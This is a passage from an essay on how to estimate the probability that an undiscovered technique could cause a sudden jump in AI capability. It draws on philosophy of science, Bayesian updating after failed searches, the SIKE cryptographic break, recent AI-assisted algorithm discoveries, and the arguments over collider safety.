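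Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all makes sense. "None of the above" seems to require a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the known ones, and nobody has such a set. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) defends the catch-all against the more common complaint that nobody could have grounds for giving it a probability. That complaint depends on the assumption that people who can't specify what a proposition contains can't know anything relevant about it.

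De Canson's counterexample is a wrapped book given to someone who has heard of novels and poetry collections but of no other kind of literary book. If the giver is an enthusiast for experimental literature, the recipient may have good reason to think the book is something else, without knowing what. Propositions a person has already heard of can be harder to judge. For example, a layperson who hears that physicists are considering supersymmetry and quantum gravity may have no idea which is likelier.

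This is a good reply to the claim that the catch-all can never have a justified probability, but it doesn't supply that probability. The recipient has evidence about how the book was chosen, because they know the giver's tastes. For a hidden technique, similar evidence would have to come from how often people's past lists left out the method or theory that later succeeded, or from some fact that nothing on the current list explains well.

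### How often the winning theory was missing from the list

The philosopher Kyle Stanford examined that record for science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often argue by elimination: they rule out every explanation but one and accept the one that remains. This works for a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. It fails if the true explanation was never among the suspects. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets out Stanford's argument in three steps:

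1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their favourite, successful theories.
2. Present scientists are therefore probably failing to conceive of them too.
3. So we should not believe present theories to the extent that they rest on elimination.

Stanford draws his evidence from detailed histories, including nineteenth-century work on heredity. In these cases, scientists thought they had considered every plausible explanation, but later scientists preferred one they had missed. He mainly challenges theories about remote subjects, such as what matter is made of or the distant history of the Earth.

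The philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, works out what this would do to the probabilities. Suppose the best theory and the catch-all each have 30 percent and the known rivals share 40. If experiments eliminate all the rivals without touching the catch-all, the best theory rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 50 percent,

and it can go no higher. Evidence can break this limit if the best theory predicts it more strongly than the catch-all does. A result with a probability of 90 percent under the theory and 30 percent under the catch-all would raise the theory to 75 percent. The trouble is the one the inspector had: nobody knows what the second figure should be.

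Ruhmkorff doubts that Stanford's history supports such a large catch-all in any particular field. The history shows that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, but not that any particular field has one now. It is also unclear where that lesson applies. Scientists can't go by whether their list looks complete, since Stanford's cases show how unreliable that impression is. They can't easily go by their field's past either. Modern genetics, for example, differs so much from nineteenth-century theories of heredity that the failures of those theories may reveal little about it.

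Ruhmkorff concludes that scientists may reasonably give the catch-all a range of probabilities, some high and some low, partly because researchers may work better if they believe their theories. That may be a good reason to let physicists choose their own values, but it doesn't help a government choose a number for its plans. Ruhmkorff's account of what would lower the catch-all's probability over time is more useful. The probability would fall if a field stayed stable for a long time despite energetic attempts to find alternatives. AI research is too young and has been too unstable to meet that condition.

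Magnus points out that in 1785, every available observation involved objects moving far too slowly to reveal the effects of special relativity. A physicist who had thought of the theory then would have had no reason to take it seriously. So an idea's later success doesn't show that earlier scientists were wrong to believe its rival on the evidence they had.

That objection is much weaker when applied to techniques. Stanford asks what scientists are entitled to believe, and the answer depends partly on how plausible an unknown theory would look today, whereas a hidden technique only has to work. A transformer built in 2012 would have beaten its rivals at scale even if experts had found the idea implausible.

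The history of AI suggests that present lists omit at least one important method. In 2012 nobody's list of ways to train language models more efficiently included the transformer, which later accounted for most of the measured gain. But few missing methods produce a decisive jump. A forecaster could reasonably give 90 percent probability to an important method being missing, and well under 1 percent to a missing method that produces such a jump. Stanford's kind of evidence is useful almost entirely for estimating the first probability.

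### Kelvin's exception

The Sun provides a harder test because the missing idea changed the answer enormously. In 1859 Charles Darwin calculated that the Weald, a region of southern England, was 300 million years old. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, challenged this figure in 1862 by arguing that the Sun could not have shone for so long, as James describes in *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862*.

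Thomson assumed that the Sun got its heat from gravity, as the matter that formed it fell together. He estimated that this had supplied at least 10 million years of heat at the present rate, and possibly 50 or 100 million if the Sun was much denser at its centre. In the essay, which he reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, he thought it "most probable" that the Sun had not lit the Earth for 100 million years and "almost certain" that it had not done so for 500 million. He was equally sure that the Sun would not last many million years more, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation".

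Nuclear fusion was such a source. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, more than nine times the limit that Thomson thought almost certain. Physicists did not yet know in 1862 that atoms had nuclei. The first sign of a problem came at the end of the century, when the discovery of radioactivity threw the best calculations of the Earth's age into doubt, according to AIP's *Kelvin, Wenner, and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth*.

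Thomson applied his exception for unknown sources only to the Sun's future. That was a mistake in logic, because a source that could keep the Sun shining for longer could also have done so in the past. If "almost certain" means at least 95 percent, he gave a total of at most 5 percent to all the ways the Sun might be older than 500 million years, including unknown sources.

Five percent may have been too low. It might have been a fair starting point if Thomson considered only physics, but he also had geological evidence, which fitted an unknown source of the Sun's heat better than his calculation. Suppose signs of a very old Earth were ten times as probable if an unknown source had kept the Sun shining for more than 500 million years as they would be otherwise. Odds of 5 to 95 would become 50 to 95, or 34 percent. Darwin's figure was rough, and Thomson distrusted it, so he might have thought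 those signs only twice as probable, which gives about 10 percent. Starting from 1 percent instead of 5, the same two assumptions give 9 and 2 percent.

A starting probability of 1 percent is hard to defend. In 1854 Thomson believed that a continuing fall of meteors kept the Sun hot, but by 1862 he had given that up. Someone whose own explanation changed within eight years should not be 99 percent sure that the list of possible explanations is complete. About 10 percent looks reasonable for 1862, though one could argue for anything from 5 to 35 percent. Even at 10 percent, Thomson should have written "probable" instead of "almost certain".

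Knowing how Thomson's exception turned out doesn't justify a higher probability, because one famous case can't show how often unknown causes upset a calculation. People remember his exception because it came true, and they have forgotten the many scientists who made similar exceptions and never needed them.

This case does show that we should give the catch-all more probability when known explanations cannot easily account for the evidence. The geologists had found rocks so old that the known sources of heat could not easily explain how the Sun had lasted long enough. Byrnes uses the human cortex in a similar way, though it is less direct evidence for a sudden jump than the rocks were for an old Sun.

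### Cars that won't start

Thomson may have given too little weight to unknown sources partly because nothing drew his attention to them. Experiments suggest that most people do the same. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw a version without three of the named branches.

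Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the total share that people who saw the full diagram had given to the missing branches, but it grew by much less.

| Branches removed | "All other problems" in the full diagram | What it should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
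| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |

In the first case people moved about a sixth of the missing probability to the catch-all, and in the second a little over a quarter. They gave the rest to the branches they could still see. The participants were students, but Fischhoff and colleagues found the same insensitivity in experienced garage mechanics, whose estimate for other problems rose only about half as much as it should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

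A failure to imagine what is missing may explain only part of this. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of causes they can't see, they may file a missing cause under a remaining branch because the labels are ambiguous, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found evidence for the first two but not the third. In the second case, people have not forgotten the cause but have counted it elsewhere, for example by treating a faulty ignition as an engine problem.

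A forecaster can't correct for the bias by multiplying "other" by three, because the researchers deliberately removed some of the most common reasons why cars fail, while a list of routes to advanced AI may omit only unlikely ones. Listing more possibilities doesn't necessarily make estimates more accurate either. In the same experiments, splitting one branch into two made people think that its causes were more common. A report that lists a dozen imaginary breakthroughs separately could therefore push readers' estimates too high, while a short list of familiar methods could keep them too low. Forecasters could check for both effects by giving one group the short list and another the long one, then comparing how much probability each group leaves for methods nobody has proposed.

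## The argument that someone would have found it already

People tend to give too little probability to methods missing from their lists, but there is also a respectable reason to keep that probability low:

1. A technique that could cause a decisive jump would be worth a huge amount to whoever found it.
2. Many able people are therefore looking for such techniques.
3. If one existed, they would probably have found it by now.
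4. They have not.

This argument holds that if the technique existed, someone would have found it already, so it probably doesn't exist. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists this among the common objections to his scenario. He associates it with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky in 2021.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on secrets

Part of that exchange was about secrets, meaning important information that hardly anyone has and that gives its holder an edge. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked whether the Wright brothers had known one. Christiano thought they had known a few useful things, but that making something valuable generally takes a lot of them. He also thought that larger returns generally attract more people. The more people had searched an area, the more confident he was that doing much better there would take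 a lot of work. He considered this an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

Christiano's position is milder than the four-step argument. He doubts that a small undiscovered idea would have a big impact without a lot of further work, but he doesn't deny that undiscovered ideas exist. In Yudkowsky's summary, a secret can exist only where the industry is tiny and the invention is nearly worthless at first.

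Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said that 20 or 200 people can sometimes do it, and that a core research group often gains little from growing beyond about 50. If so, spending a thousand times as much doesn't make an industry's search a thousand times as effective. He also questioned whether offering large rewards reliably gets the desired result. Apple could have offered almost any sum for a successor 90 percent as good as Steve Jobs, but Yudkowsky said Jobs looked for one and failed. He had the story second-hand, though, and Christiano reasonably replied that other technologies and past AI benchmarks are much closer comparisons.

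Bensinger argued that even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect facts nobody knows. Before physicists had studied the nucleus, investors could not have known how easy a nuclear weapon would be to build. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended relying on the base rate. He argued that if sudden large impacts are rare in a great many fields, there is probably some reason that applies to AI too, even if nobody knows what it is.

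In a later discussion, a commenter objected that Christiano's predictions depend on how broadly one defines a field. Before the Wright brothers, few people worked on heavier-than-air flight, but a fair number worked on flight if we count balloons and airships. Likewise, many people work on AI, but few may be working on the particular approach that succeeds. Christiano replied that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new technology overtakes the old one, whereas in a big field people usually notice and invest well before then. This seems a good reason to expect warning of a breakthrough, but a weaker reason to think the technique doesn't exist, since it assumes that the new approach has already appeared in some weak form.

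Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. He offers four exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, nuclear chain reactions (arguably), and the torpedo bat, an unusually shaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025. Most of these are weak counterexamples, because they show only that people overlook things when few are looking. Luggage and baseball bats never attracted anything like the research effort that goes into AI, and few people could have seen in advance what Bitcoin would be worth.

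He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. (Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude.) Byrnes argues that a long search can fail just because the problem is hard, and that the answer may still be simple. The Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomials, is a better example. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes how Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped to refute it in 2026. The counterexample is a plain list of polynomials that any mathematician can check by hand, yet nobody had found one since 1939.

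### How much a failed search should change a credence

Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that the technique exists. Let d be the probability that the search would have found it by now if it does. If the technique doesn't exist, the search is certain to fail, and if it does exist, the search fails with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it exists, given that nobody has found it, is

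p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Probability before the search (p) | After failure, if d = 0.5 | After failure, if d = 0.9 | After failure, if d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% | 4% |

A failed search multiplies the odds that the technique exists by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the search would have found the technique if it existed. Anyone who thinks the search has cut those odds a thousandfold must be 99.9 percent sure that it would have succeeded. Few people would claim that about any search for an idea, so a failed search can make a hidden technique much less likely but can seldom make its probability negligible.

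If p is 1, the result is 1 whatever the value of d. Byrnes says his strongest reply is that the human cortex proves there are important undiscovered insights about learning. If he is right, decades of failure aren't evidence against their existence, but they do make an early discovery less likely, because they suggest that the insights are hard to find. The failed search also counts against the more specific claim that one of these insights would produce a decisive jump on cheap hardware, because p for that claim is well below 1.

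Some of Byrnes's readers question the fourth premise instead. They suspect the cortex may work much like existing neural networks, in which case researchers have already found the technique without recognising it. That would remove the mystery and most of the reason to expect a jump.

### Why a large search can miss

The value of d depends on how large and how varied the search is. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have an independent 0.3 percent chance of finding the technique. Together they have a 95 percent chance. If they instead work in ten schools of 100 people, and everyone in a school tries the same ideas, there are only ten independent attempts, and the chance is 3 percent.

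AI researchers do seem to have concentrated on similar designs. A reader of Byrnes's essay listed several, including Mamba and xLSTM, that roughly match the transformer but don't substantially beat it. The reader took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the designs might all hit the same limit because they share the same overall approach. These results fit both views, because they come from a thorough search of designs similar to the transformer and provide little evidence about other approaches.

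A blind spot shared by everyone searching limits how much a failed search can lower the probability that a technique exists. If there is a 30 percent chance that the technique, assuming it exists, lies somewhere nobody is looking, then d, the probability that the search would have found it, can't exceed 0.7, however many people join. If the probability that it exists was p = 0.3 before the search, a failed search can't lower it below 11 percent.

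Years in which nobody could have tested the idea should not count as part of the search. If researchers make discoveries at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, then d = 1 − e^(−0.1T) after T years. Forty years of failure would make d 98 percent and lower a p of 30 percent to less than 1 percent. But if hardware has been good enough to test the idea for only the last five years, d is 39 percent and the probability falls only to 21 percent.

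Another reply to Byrnes estimates that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030. Until recently, then, few groups could afford even one such run, let alone the many failed runs that research involves.

This excuse works less well for Byrnes, because he expects the new paradigm to need only about 2 × 10²² operations. If prices fell at the same rate in the past, a run of that size cost $200,000 in about 2018. Many laboratories have been able to afford one for years, and smaller experiments for longer. In general, failure to find a technique is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist when the technique is cheaper to try.

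The argument also assumes that anyone who found the technique would announce it. Suppose a finder would keep quiet with probability s. The chance of an announcement, if the technique exists, is then d(1 − s), which replaces d in the formula. With p = 0.3, d = 0.9 and s = 0.3, the probability that the technique exists is about 14 percent instead of 4. Of those 14 percentage points, 10 are the probability that somebody already has it.

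Secrecy on this scale is hard to maintain for long. Christiano noted in 2021 that when something seems to appear suddenly, it is usually because a big private project has been working on it quietly, and he thought such surprises were becoming rarer. Others would also presumably notice a technique that caused a decisive jump once its finder used it. So s may be high for a few months after a discovery but should be low over several years.

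### The no-alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied a similar argument. Physicists sometimes trust a theory that nobody can yet test, partly because long efforts to find an alternative have failed. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask in *The No Alternatives Argument* when such a failure supports the theory.

The failure can't support it directly, because the theory makes no prediction about whether physicists will find rivals. They therefore introduce an intermediate quantity, Y, the number of adequate alternatives. If Y is small, a failure to find one is less surprising. A small Y also makes it likelier that scientists have already hit on the right theory. Failure then raises the probability of the theory under five conditions:

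- Once we know Y, the failure tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of Y.
- More alternatives never make failure likelier, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make it likelier that the present theory is right.
- For at least two values of Y that we consider possible, the larger one makes both failure and the theory strictly less probable.

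The proof also covers people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain. This kind of reasoning succeeded with the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles get their mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that no alternative could account for the data, and they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find signs of the mechanism, which it did.

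The conditions are mild, but the last one can fail for a hidden technique. If everyone searches in the same place and the technique would be somewhere else, they are equally likely to fail whether or not it exists, so their failure is no evidence (d = 0).

Even when all five conditions hold, a search may have failed because the problem is too hard for current science. Dawid and colleagues show that the failure supports both this explanation and the theory, and may support the explanation more strongly. They can't say in general which gains more support, because that depends on what each scientist believed beforehand.

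Uncertainty about how hard a technique is to find matters most when a search fails repeatedly. Suppose p is 30 percent and each round of searching lasts ten years. One forecaster is sure that each round has a 50 percent chance of finding the technique if it exists. Another thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 90 percent chance per round, or hard, with a 10 percent chance.

| Failed rounds | Probability it exists, if d is known to be 50% | Probability it exists, if d is either 90% or 10% |
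|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.0% |

The forecasters agree after one failure. But the second has also learned that the technique, if it exists, is probably hard to find, so the next round has only an 18 percent chance of finding it. Later failures are therefore much less surprising and informative to the second forecaster. After a century without success, the first forecaster is nearly certain that the technique doesn't exist, while the second still gives it a 7 percent chance of existing. The second forecaster's approach is more sensible for most open problems, since hardly anyone knows in advance how hard a discovery will be.

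Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives from the record of similar theories in the same research programme. The equivalent for techniques is to check how often someone succeeded after a thorough search had failed. Cryptography and the theory of algorithms are good places to look, because experts in both fields spend much of their time trying to find methods that they hope or believe don't exist.

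### An encryption scheme that broke in an hour

SIKE is a method designed to let two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel, even if an eavesdropper has a quantum computer. Its core protocol, SIDH, dates from 2011. On 5 July 2022 the American standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its contest for such methods. At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, whose attack broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

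In SIDH, each party starts from the same public elliptic curve, applies a secret map to reach another curve, and publishes that curve. To make the exchange work, each also publishes where the map sends certain points. Castryck and Decru's attack used this extra information, a special property of the starting curve, and a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 about gluing curves together and splitting them apart.

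The theorem lets the attacker test a guess about a small part of the secret, much as a thief could test one dial of a combination lock if each dial clicked at the right position. A lock with 100 dials, with two positions each, has about 10³⁰ combinations, but a thief who can hear each dial click needs at most 200 tries.

Castryck and Decru's 2023 slides of the same title give about p^(1/4) steps for the best general attack before theirs, where p is a large prime that sets the scheme's strength. For the smallest version, p is about 2⁴³⁴, so the older attack needs some 5 × 10³² steps, which would take about 10¹⁶ years at a billion steps a second. Larger versions gave little protection against the new attack. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours to break the three stronger versions, and under five minutes for a small one on which Microsoft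 had offered a $50,000 prize.

Unlike suitcases, SIKE had experts trying to break it for 11 years, with prizes and reputations at stake. Kani's theorem was available throughout. Partial successes included attacks on a variant with unbalanced parameters and on reused keys, but neither broke the scheme itself. Anyone who took those 11 years of failure as near-proof of safety would have been badly wrong.

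The experts may still have been reasonable. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.8, someone in early July 2022 would have given an 8 percent chance that a practical attack existed. Events with an 8 percent probability happen fairly often, so one of them is not much evidence against the estimate. Like Thomson's exception about the Sun, SIKE is famous because of how it turned out, so it can't show how often long scrutiny misses a fatal attack.

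Within its narrow field, the attack was about as close to a decisive jump as an idea can come. It worked on ordinary hardware from the first day, and weaker versions had given little warning. Others caught up quickly once they had read it. NCC Group's *Eurocrypt 2023 Death of a KEM* mentions a second team that worked on a more direct attack that same summer. Nobody knows how long others would have taken to find the attack if Castryck and Decru had kept it secret.

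### Old algorithms that were not the best possible

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Standard methods take about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second. People had found faster methods, but the speedups were smaller than any fixed power of n, and many computer scientists came to assume that larger ones were impossible. They used these two assumptions, called the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

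Both hypotheses turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), gives algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. Claude found the main algorithm, and the two authors simplified and extended it.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into matrix multiplication where only a few entries of the answer matter. Ordinary fast multiplication computes every entry, so it seemed useless here. The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which repeatedly applies an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. It skips any branch of the calculation that contributes only to unwanted entries. Most fast methods would save little work this way, but Schönhage's identity happens to have the right structure.

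Both main ingredients had therefore been in print for more than 40 years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with a better-known identity from 1990 and failed. They note that specialists usually describe these identities in a mathematical language designed to hide the features the new algorithm uses. This is a clear example of a shared blind spot, where adding more researchers with the same habits might have raised d only a little.

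Claude was not looking for the algorithm either. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a way to solve that problem in one session with no human input. Anthropic shared the result with the two authors in September under a confidentiality agreement, so for some weeks only a few people knew that the hypotheses were false.

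There had been hints. Researchers already knew that about n log² n comparisons of certain kinds between the numbers were enough to solve 3SUM, not counting any other work. This is a little like the evidence from the cortex, which showed that a much more efficient solution existed in another setting but not how to get one on a computer.

The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6 percent smaller than n². The saving would not reach a factor of two until the list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Even these comparisons overstate the benefit, because they ignore fixed overhead that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. They focused on a simple proof, and several steps lose much of the saving, so the exponents will probably improve. But nobody has yet shown that the idea can lead to a practical program.

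Faster algorithms for the Fourier transform followed within days. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 the standard method has taken about n log n steps for n data points. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In November the company proved that the lowest possible number of steps in the standard linear-circuit model is about n√(log n). For a million data points, that is at most about 4.5 times fewer steps than the standard method takes, if the constant factors are equal.

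| Problem | Standard method or scheme since | What the discovery changed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking SIKE | 2011 | From about 10¹⁶ years to an hour |
| 3SUM, a billion numbers | At least 1995 | 1.6% fewer steps, before much larger fixed costs |
| Shortest paths, a million points | 1962 | 0.7% fewer steps, before much larger fixed costs |
| Fourier transform, a million points | 1965 | At most about 4.5 times fewer steps, before fixed costs |

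In all four cases, more than a decade of searching had failed to find a technique that existed. Only the attack on SIKE was decisive. Whether a better method exists is therefore a separate question from how much better it is, and the length of the failed search was no guide to the size of the improvement.

### What changes when the searchers change

Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted another long-standing assumption later in October 2026, and that both companies date their model's discovery to 16 October. The assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, dates from 1999 and concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to choose true or false for each of n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions with at most three variables each. According to the hypothesis, the time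 needed must grow exponentially with n. This result is also purely theoretical and does not make software faster.

Ryan Williams of MIT had spent years trying to refute a stronger version of the hypothesis. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes an interview in which Williams recalls that these attempts failed in "completely catastrophic and ridiculous" ways, though they led to solutions of other problems. Williams still did not believe the hypothesis, partly because related problems had faster algorithms. That judgement was correct, since OpenAI's algorithm refutes the stronger version too. Williams had in effect assigned a high p and a low d, so did not take repeated failure as a sign that there was nothing to find.

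The timing suggests that d depends heavily on who is searching. People had failed for 27 years, and then two companies' models succeeded at almost the same time, presumably because both had recently become good enough. A failed search by people alone is therefore weaker evidence against a discovery than it was a few years ago, at least for problems that AI can work on.

It is less clear how far this applies to new ways of building AI. A computer can check a proof at once, but testing a new learning algorithm takes experiments, and its advantage may appear only at large scale. As AI systems do more of the research, though, they should be able to try many neglected approaches quickly and cheaply. They may find something that people missed. If they don't, their failure will be better evidence than the human record that nothing was missed, provided that they don't simply repeat the habits of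 the researchers whose work they learned from.

The four premises are most persuasive for a large gain that is easy to test and close to what many people already do. They are much weaker for an approach that few have tried. They also don't support a single probability for "a breakthrough", because p and d vary with the size of the gain. Someone might be 99 percent sure that a better way to train language models exists, and a failed search with d = 0.5 would lower that only to 98 percent. The same person might start at 5 percent for a technique that causes a decisive jump, and the same failure would lower that to 2.6 percent.

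## Arguments that a discovery is impossible, and the chance that they are wrong

When a search fails, the searchers may have looked in the wrong place. An argument that a technique is impossible seems stronger, because it also covers the places where nobody has looked. But such arguments sometimes contain mistakes, so a forecaster has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

### The formula

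Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the report's argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

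The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if there is one. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. For a claim that X is impossible, P(X | A) is zero and the second term is the entire probability.

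An obvious objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the estimate. Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong raises the estimated probability of X whenever X is more likely if the argument is flawed than if it is sound. This is usually the case when the argument puts the probability at one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. The correction lowers the estimate when an argument makes X nearly certain, so anyone whose argument gives 99.9 percent confidence in a decisive jump should lower that figure. The correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities.

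Even if we doubt the formula and give the report's figure a 90 percent chance of being right, the estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model says which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out their paths. The argument is sound if the theory (T) and model (M) are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculation (C) is correct. Assuming that slips in the calculation don't depend on the other two,

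P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

With 99 percent confidence in each part, there is still a 3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere.

To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2 percent of drug doses were wrong, even though lives were at stake. They think physicists are more accurate at arithmetic, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of about one in a thousand for each simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors.

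Their example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers understood the physics but left out a contribution from lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Their example of a failure of theory is Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, which left out the then unknown heat from radioactivity.

Retractions give a rough estimate of how many published papers are seriously flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The 11 percent figure is too high as an estimate of serious flaws, because most of those errors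 were in rounding or copying and need not change a paper's conclusion.

Because any argument that a discovery is impossible may be flawed, it helps to have several independent arguments for that conclusion. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Independence is hard to get, though. If a tenth of each argument's risk comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 10,000.

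### Particle colliders

This problem has come up repeatedly with particle colliders. In 1999, shortly before the RHIC collider near New York started up, critics worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar and often more violent collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or stars.

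The weakness in this argument was that anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon flies off at high speed, while a head-on collision in a machine may leave its products almost at rest, with more time to react. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Some of the resulting strange matter would slow down, fall into newly forming stars and make them explode. The team used the observed number of stellar explosions to calculate a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

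The calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the wider case for safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most surviving observers would be on planets that formed early. Their limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so the correction didn't make the risk look larger.

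The argument over black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN, changed more often. Johnson (2017) gives the history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*.

| Year | Reason for thinking there was no danger | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole | In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions |
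| 2003 | Any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation | Nobody had observed this radiation, and a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004 |
| 2008 | Even black holes that did not evaporate would be harmless | The conclusion depends on models of gravity and of dense stars |

The 2008 paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, made three arguments. First, several different physical theories imply that black holes evaporate. Second, if black holes were stable, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those from a collider to be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless, and known physics suggests they couldn't. Third, if they could, they would either take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 10 percent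 chance of failing, even after the previous ones had failed, all three would fail one time in a thousand.

The people who made these arguments were less independent of one another than the arguments were. All five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division. A CERN theorist later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson also describes a collider magnet that exploded during a test in 2007. Its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and reviewers missed the mistake in four engineering reviews. If each review had had an independent 20 percent chance of missing it, all four would have done so only about once in 600 cases, so it is more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot.

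Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, the probability that it kills all 6.5 billion people then alive must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety case has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

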